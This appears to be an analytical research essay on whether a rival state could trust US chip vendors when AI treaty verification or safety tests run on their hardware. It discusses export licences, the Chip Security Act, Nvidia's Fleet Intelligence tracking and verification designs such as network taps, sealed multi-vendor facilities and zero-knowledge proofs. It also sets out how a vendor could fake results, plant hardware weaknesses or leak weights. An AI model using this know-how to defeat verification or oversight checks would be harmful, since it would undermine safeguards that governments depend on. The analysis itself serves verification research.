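A government could also use export licences to reward a vendor for secret help, and nobody outside would know the reason for the approvals. Washington has approved exports of Nvidia's H200, but there is no public evidence that it did so in return for such help.

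The administration also took a direct financial interest in these sales. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China in return for licences. When President Trump approved H200 sales that December, he set the government's share at 25%. If a deception were exposed and closed the Chinese market, the Treasury would lose money too. But even if all 880,000 approved chips sold for $30,000 each, the government's quarter would be $6.6 billion, a small sum for a government deciding whether to cheat on a treaty about dangerous AI.

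That same August the government acquired about 10% of Intel for $8.9 billion, using money it had already awarded to the company but not yet paid. The government got no seat on the board. A month later Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel.

If the protected test also used an Intel processor, China would be trusting a company partly owned by the government it was checking. A tenth of the shares gives Washington far less control than the CIA and the BND had over Crypto AG, and Intel's other shareholders would still want it to protect its sales. Even so, a Chinese official would find it hard to describe Intel as independent of Washington.

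### A rule that reaches third countries

The threat of losing customers is supposed to deter the vendor, and the newest restrictions affect those customers. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, according to the department's export-control bureau (BIS, 2026).

An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.

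The rule can apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner later starts renting them to Chinese customers, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The department also claims that renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, although many companies had thought it was allowed. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) pokes fun at the claim that the ban existed all along. Companies that may have unknowingly broken the law have an extra reason to stay on good terms with the department.

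The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception for qualifying companies with American headquarters. An American cloud company operating in Malaysia may therefore get the chips without the US licence that a Malaysian competitor needs.

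This changes the vendor's calculation because Washington can take away some of the same sales that exposure would put at risk. Suppose the government responds to a refusal by withholding licences worth a quarter of the vendor's $80 billion foreign profit for a year. R, the cost of refusing, then rises from $10 billion to $20 billion. With $48 billion of sales at risk from exposure, the vendor now refuses only if the chance of exposure is above about 42%. If the government blocked 60% of the foreign profit for a year, refusing would cost $48 billion, and the vendor would do no better by refusing even if exposure were certain.

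A government could not easily carry out a threat on that scale. It would have to explain to foreign governments and investors why it had suddenly stopped approving exports, and American shareholders would lose money. A smaller threat would be easier to disguise. If one batch of licences took six months longer than usual, few people outside the company would suspect anything.

China's Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, condemned the rule as "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", as reported in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. South-East Asian governments were more cooperative about the smuggling that had prompted much of the rule. Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country did not enforce American export controls but did not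 want companies to use Singapore to get around them.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may go further with the Chip Security Act, which would require chipmakers to check where advanced AI chips are and tell the government if they suspect prohibited users have them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The Senate then included it in its version of the annual defence bill, along with two other bills on chip exports. The administration had offered comments on the package but had not endorsed it by 11 November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

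The measures were still pending on 3 December. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reports that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of them would pass at up to 65%.

The bill is milder than the Chinese regulator's statement implied. Companies could comply through signals from the chip, site inspections or sworn declarations. According to CSIS, an early draft prohibited features that would weaken a chip's security or disable it without due process. The draft did not explain how to verify a chip's location if an attacker had broken into the chip's protected area.

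Nvidia's position on the bill has been unclear. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which it belongs, called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could certainly meet the requirements, but had never put this in writing. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), relaying an interview in MIT Technology Review, reports that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. As a cosponsor, Foster had a reason to tell this story. If he is right, a member of Congress knew more about what the chips could do than Nvidia's foreign customers did.

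Foster also plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before going online. A government that could refuse the licence could stop the chip from working. This is close to the remote off-switch that Nvidia said in 2025 its chips should never have.

### The chief executive's resignation and return

Nvidia's relations with Washington became much worse in late October 2026. The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, was working for Chinese intelligence and had a close relationship with Huang. American and Singaporean authorities were already investigating Megaspeed over suspected chip smuggling. Beijing called the spying claims unfounded, and Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

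Huang admitted the relationship in November but said he did not believe the woman was a spy and that he had given her no confidential information. He resigned on 12 November as the board reportedly prepared to remove him. On 17 November the board said it did not intend to bring him back, but by 23 November it had reinstated him. Trump and Vice President JD Vance had both pressed the directors. *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026) reports that Trump told CNBC he did not think the board would have acted without him.

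The board of one of the world's most valuable companies reversed a public decision in under a week after the president intervened. A Chinese official weighing the reputation argument has reason to take this seriously, because the argument assumes that directors will protect shareholders' interests against the government. The share price had collapsed, so these directors may have thought they were protecting shareholders, and the episode does not prove that they would accept a demand that hurt the company. But Huang now owes his job partly to the president, who might one day ask him for a favour.

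Lau and colleagues write that Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after the resignation. If being caught helping with a deception cost a vendor that much, it would accept a $10 billion government penalty for refusing to help whenever the chance of exposure was above 1%.

But investors were reacting to the loss of the founder and the prospect of tougher export controls. A company caught helping Washington deceive Beijing might keep both its chief executive and its support in Congress. As with Supermicro in 2018, the business also suffered no matching collapse. Five days after the resignation, Nvidia forecast record sales.

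The fall in the share price bears more directly on the home government's incentives. Trump acknowledged that worries about the stock market helped persuade him to support Huang's return, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*. A president who reacts that way might hesitate to risk a scandal that could wreck Nvidia. But he might also do whatever he could to rescue the company afterwards, which would lower Nvidia's expected loss from helping the government cheat.

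### Fleet Intelligence

In its 2025 reply to China, Nvidia distinguished hidden hardware controls from software that customers choose to run, such as the feature that finds a lost phone. That December it introduced software of the second kind, an open-source monitoring program called Fleet Intelligence that customers install on their own servers. It reports on the condition of their GPUs, uses cryptography to check that the chips are genuine, and can estimate the chips' location from how long network messages take to arrive.

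Location tracking was optional at first, and Nvidia did not automatically receive every customer's location data. Nvidia then began requiring it for South-East Asian cloud companies that wanted to become official partners, which get preferred access to chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Nvidia also reportedly told cloud companies to do at least 51% of their business with customers outside China. The summary of *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes one reaction: "It will definitely hurt business."

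On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang was due to testify in the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. For Commerce Department audits, the tool will verify which chips these companies have and where the chips are, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

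The company did not say when the requirement would start, whether it covers older equipment, or whether there is a penalty for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The tool covered just over 100,000 GPUs at the time. At $30,000 each, those would be worth about $3 billion, less than 3% of Nvidia's data-centre sales in one quarter.

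Announced tracking is very different from the secret deception that would worry China in an AI agreement. Customers know about Fleet Intelligence, and anyone can read its code. *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), warned readers not to mistake the software for a built-in GPS locator or a remote off-switch. A vendor that is open with its customers about what it is doing gives them no reason to think it would lie to them.

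Yet the sequence shows how far Nvidia moved under pressure. A customer's consent means less when it could lose access to the chips by refusing. Nvidia also adopted the requirement for the benefit of American auditors, and foreign customers are unlikely to have asked for it.

Some buyers accepted the tool readily. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a regional hub in Malaysia, said it would adopt the tool if that helped its customers get approval for GPUs. Its head of sales, Richard Rudometkin, worried that the wider American rules were "vilifying an entire region" but was willing to go along with them. We would expect a buyer without an alternative supplier to behave this way.

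### "America's national security comes first"

Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He conceded that smugglers had taken servers containing Nvidia chips into China, but said the company had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer who would divert them. In 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and shortly before the hearing he had said Nvidia had counted all of Megaspeed's GPUs. He told the senators that Megaspeed had not seemed to want Nvidia to look in all the boxes, and that Nvidia had stopped selling to it.

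The Justice Department has sent Nvidia subpoenas in its smuggling investigations but does not regard the company as a target, according to an unnamed source in KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

The senators complained that Nvidia had put its sales ahead of its country. Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of "boosting the profits of his company by putting America's national security at risk". The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said in his opening statement that "allegiance to this country is not negotiable" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

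The complaint that Nvidia cared too little about Washington's interests is perhaps the best evidence China has for the reputation argument. Nvidia had lobbied for years to sell to Chinese customers against the wishes of many American officials. A company like that might well be reluctant to risk its business to help Washington cheat.

Huang's written statement to the committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), was meant to answer the complaint. He wrote that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is "to comply fully". He added that "America's national security comes first."

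Both sentences concerned export policy, and almost any American chief executive would have told the Senate the same. Huang did not say that Nvidia would build a backdoor or sign a false report, and obeying a public export law is not evidence that it would. But he also did not promise that Nvidia would refuse an improper request. He was trying to keep Washington's confidence, and could hardly have made Beijing the kind of promise that Huawei's founder made to foreign customers.

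Huang also said that Nvidia had created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice-president of global intelligence, and that its board had a new committee on national security and export controls. He said he wanted national security to be "paramount throughout our organization" and promised to share information with the government.

These are sensible steps for a company whose chips keep reaching smugglers. They also give American officials a small group of senior people at Nvidia to talk to about secret matters. Huang argued in the same statement that the United States benefits when the world builds its AI on American technology. If Washington agrees, it has its own reason to protect foreign buyers' trust in Nvidia. But in November 2026 it tightened controls on buyers in five countries at once, apparently judging that most of them would keep buying American chips anyway.

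## How proposals for verifying AI agreements treat the chip vendor

Researchers who design verification schemes generally plan for a vendor that sides with its government, which is consistent with Huang's assurance that national security comes first. They look for safeguards other than the vendor's fear of losing customers.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya assumes that a state under inspection may be "a colluding pact of a government and all its domestic companies". Cankaya considers it unlikely that states will trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, "let alone their own governments". Baker and colleagues likewise consider the case where chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users all work together against the state doing the checking. Many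 of the security experts interviewed by Baker's team said that such collusion differed from the threats they usually plan for.

Baker and colleagues treat commercial incentives as a reason to expect weak security. Better protection can slow a chip down or delay its release, and one hardware specialist told them it was "very difficult" to persuade companies to accept those drawbacks. They also note that companies often face fairly low penalties for poor cybersecurity, so a vendor that passed off a planted flaw as a mistake might be punished only lightly.

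Cankaya relies on deterring governments rather than vendors. Using Aumann and Lindell's model of a covert adversary, the paper compares a state's gain from cheating with its expected loss. A vendor's calculation is similar, but a vendor loses sales only if buyers in countries such as Germany or India believe the accusation, whereas China can punish the United States on its own by leaving the agreement.

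### Opening the design

One remedy keeps the check on or beside the AI chip but relies on a design that both sides can examine instead of the vendor's assurances. Aarne and Petrie's reports on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees take this approach. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a secure processor that works alongside the AI chip and could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with. A protective enclosure could destroy the chip if somebody tampered with it.

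An open design should raise p, the chance that a vendor's complicity is discovered, because more people can look for a planted weakness. It may also lower L, the sales at risk. If any company can make the part, none will earn the extra profit that keeps a seller honest in Klein and Leffler's model, so outside scrutiny would have to keep vendors honest instead.

It is doubtful that such scrutiny works well. Baker and colleagues warn that an open security component could be a decoy that the rest of the chip never really uses. Cankaya points out that arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival nuclear powers would both trust, and have failed with anything beyond extremely simple chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Ilhan and others of ways to verify a chip's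 design and manufacture. The survey found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

An open design also leaves the vendor in control of its signing keys. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifying state might take over the vendor's authority to approve firmware. The vendor could then no longer approve altered firmware by itself, so it would have less to falsify. But someone would still have to create the secret keys inside the chips, and might keep copies. Baker and colleagues list secure key generation among the unsolved difficulties.

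The delay would depend on where the component goes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that developers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Building the protection into the AI chips themselves could mean replacing millions of them. Vendors may also object to revealing their designs, although Baker and colleagues note that thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading companies' chip technology.

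Funding has been small for a project of this kind. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million for a wider group of hardware mechanisms in 2025. Even at the top of that range, the two years' funding combined would buy fewer than 500 H100s at $30,000 each.

### Checking from outside the chip

Baker and colleagues do not want an agreement to depend on chips from untrusted suppliers, so they add five other layers of verification to the security features on the chip. Two use separate devices, with taps recording network traffic and sensors measuring things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. They intend each layer to be able to verify compliance by itself once researchers have solved its technical problems.

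Network taps come closest to removing the need to trust the AI chip vendor. Harack and colleagues proposed a digital perimeter that would record a data centre's traffic, and Cankaya and colleagues have since specified a device to do this. The device computes a cryptographic fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves and sends China only the fingerprints, while the American operator keeps the data. China can later pick some fingerprints and demand that the matching data go into a sealed facility, where computers rerun the work and check the result.

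Each side also has to trust the tap. Cankaya and colleagues use passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre between two cables, so the two sides don't need a processor they both trust. The American operator receives a copy of everything the device sends to China and can compute the same fingerprints to confirm that nothing else is leaving. A splitter contains no software or circuits, so inspectors can examine it far more easily than a chip.

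Checking records in this way also costs less than checking chips, because nobody has to destroy any hardware. If one record in 1,000 is false, China needs about as many random checks as it would if one chip in 1,000 were altered. For a safety test, China would not need to sample, because it would know which record to ask for.

Under this system, a false report signed by Nvidia would achieve little, because it would also have to match the recorded traffic and the rerun. Washington would therefore have less reason to ask for Nvidia's help.

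The system could be fairly cheap if it works. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months, plus a modest amount for parts. Cankaya wants the complete system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, those limits would be $300 million and $30 million.

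Cankaya's aim of installing it within weeks or months is much more ambitious, because important parts do not exist yet. Nobody has built the traffic-cleaning part of the tap in the fixed, software-free form that a treaty would probably need. Guards and sensors would also have to stop the operator from sending data around the tap, for example by radio or through the power lines. Rerunning an AI model can also give slightly different numbers on different hardware, which could hide cheating or cause false alarms. Cankaya believes detailed records of the original computation solve this problem, but has not yet made the method efficient.

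Power sensors would be less useful against a false report. They might reveal a large secret training run, but Baker and colleagues expect the sensors' margins of error to be large enough to hide a small violation, and faking one test might use hardly any extra power.

The verification layers that rely on people still depend on the vendor, but they make its cheating more likely to be discovered. Baker and colleagues suggest rewards for whistleblowers and regular meetings between employees and the verifying state. An interviewee with experience in chip manufacturing told them that many people would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design, because it requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail.

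Such a programme could do a good deal to deter a vendor from putting a weakness in the design. If it doubled the leak rate that Grimes calculated for the FBI laboratory, the chance that a secret shared by 50 insiders comes out within ten years would rise from 11.5% to about 21.5%, just enough to make the hypothetical vendor with $48 billion at risk refuse. A false signature might involve only five insiders, and the chance of exposure over the same period would then be about 2.4%, even at the doubled rate.

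Personnel programmes need little new technology, so states could start them soonest. They might become less effective if AI systems take over more of the work and fewer people know what a company is doing.

### Two machines under rival governments

The sealed facility raises the same question, because somebody has to supply its computers. Cankaya recommends at least three separate systems with different hardware, software and suppliers: one that the inspected state trusts, one that the verifying state trusts, and one that a third party trusts. All the systems receive the same data, and no result leaves the facility unless their results agree.

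Comparing even two machines from different vendors can make a false report much less likely. Suppose China accepts a test result only if an American vendor's machine and a Chinese vendor's machine give the same answer. Suppose also that Washington has a 30% chance of getting the American vendor to falsify its answer, and a 2% chance of getting the Chinese machine to give the same false answer, perhaps by recruiting an engineer. If the two are independent, the chance of a false report is 0.30 × 0.02, or 0.6%. Even if the American vendor were certain to help, that chance would be only 2%, so China would hardly need to care about the vendor's reputation.

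Independence here means that controlling the American machine does not make it easier to control the Chinese one. The two would not be independent if they shared a flawed component or copied the same software. The table also includes the chance that Washington knows of a shared weakness that lets it falsify both answers.

| Chance of a usable shared weakness | Chance of a false report |
|---|---|
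| None | 0.6% |
| 1% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 5.6% |
| 10% | 10.5% |

If there is a 5% chance that the machines share a weakness, the risk is about nine times what it would be if they were independent, and nearly all of it comes from that shared weakness. China would gain more from making the machines different from one another than from finding a vendor with a better reputation.

So few companies can produce advanced AI chips that it is hard to use chips from different vendors. Cankaya proposes giving the security work to small, simple computers that each side makes for itself, and using ordinary AI chips only for the heavy calculation. When the facility reruns a piece of work, the AI chip receives the inputs but not the answer that the operator claimed, so a rigged chip cannot simply copy that answer. The simple computer then compares the two results. Nvidia could still supply the AI chips without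 anyone having to trust it about the result.

Washington would gain little from a false answer that the second machine is likely to contradict, so it has less reason to offer the American vendor a reward for lying or threaten a penalty for refusing. If the vendor lies anyway, the mismatch appears immediately, but it does not show which machine was wrong, or whether the cause was dishonesty or a fault. The vendor could blame the Chinese machine, and buyers elsewhere might not know whom to believe. A third machine would help, though Cankaya leaves open how the two sides should settle such disputes.

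Requiring the machines to agree also gives each side a veto. China could delay the release of an American model by rigging its own machine to contradict a genuine pass. An agreement would need rules for repeating the test and examining the machines. Without them, China could gain as much from a false alarm as the United States would from a false pass.

Extra machines also create more chances for secrets to leak, as Schnabl and colleagues noted about running an audit on several technologies. If each of three machines had an independent 2% chance of leaking the model's weights or the test questions, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5.9%. Cankaya would limit this risk by sealing the room and letting both sides see everything that leaves it. Even then, a rigged machine could leak one bit by giving a different result from the others, so the governments would have to agree in advance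 on how many faults to tolerate.

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the sealed room. They let one party prove that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the private data it used. China could check the proof on its own computers, without trusting the American vendor to report the result honestly. The method is still slow. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens (pieces of text) once. Existing systems also handle the rounding in AI calculations only approximately, and most reveal the model's general structure.

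### Where a vendor's reputation may be enough

Few users of protected computing need defences against a hostile state and all of its companies. If one AI developer tests another's model on rented chips, the vendor's government probably has no interest in the result. Suppose a developer secretly offered the vendor $10 million to fake a pass. The vendor should refuse if the chance of exposure is above about 0.08%, even if exposure would cost it only $12 billion, the smallest loss considered earlier. By refusing, it would lose only the bribe. The companies it deceived might also be its customers, who tend to punish misconduct more than outsiders do.

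The double-blind test of Google DeepMind's model and a national regulator's test of a domestic developer are close to the case where the vendor's home government does the checking. That government has much less reason to want a false answer and can investigate the vendor if it suspects one.

Allied governments running routine evaluations could also rely on a vendor's reputation, but they should be more careful about what they put into the machine. The US government may have little reason to fake a British safety test, but it might still want to read British secrets. Crypto AG's American owners were willing to sell weak cipher machines to NATO members. The rehearsal by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute avoided this risk by using a public model and a few rows of data.

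Even in these cases, a vendor's reputation protects only against the vendor's dishonesty. Baker and colleagues expect outsiders to be able to break the security features in current AI chips, and they cite a graduate student who used a laptop to defeat one of Intel's certified security modules in 2020. So a company that completely trusts its chip vendor might still want to keep its most valuable model off a machine that a competitor controls.
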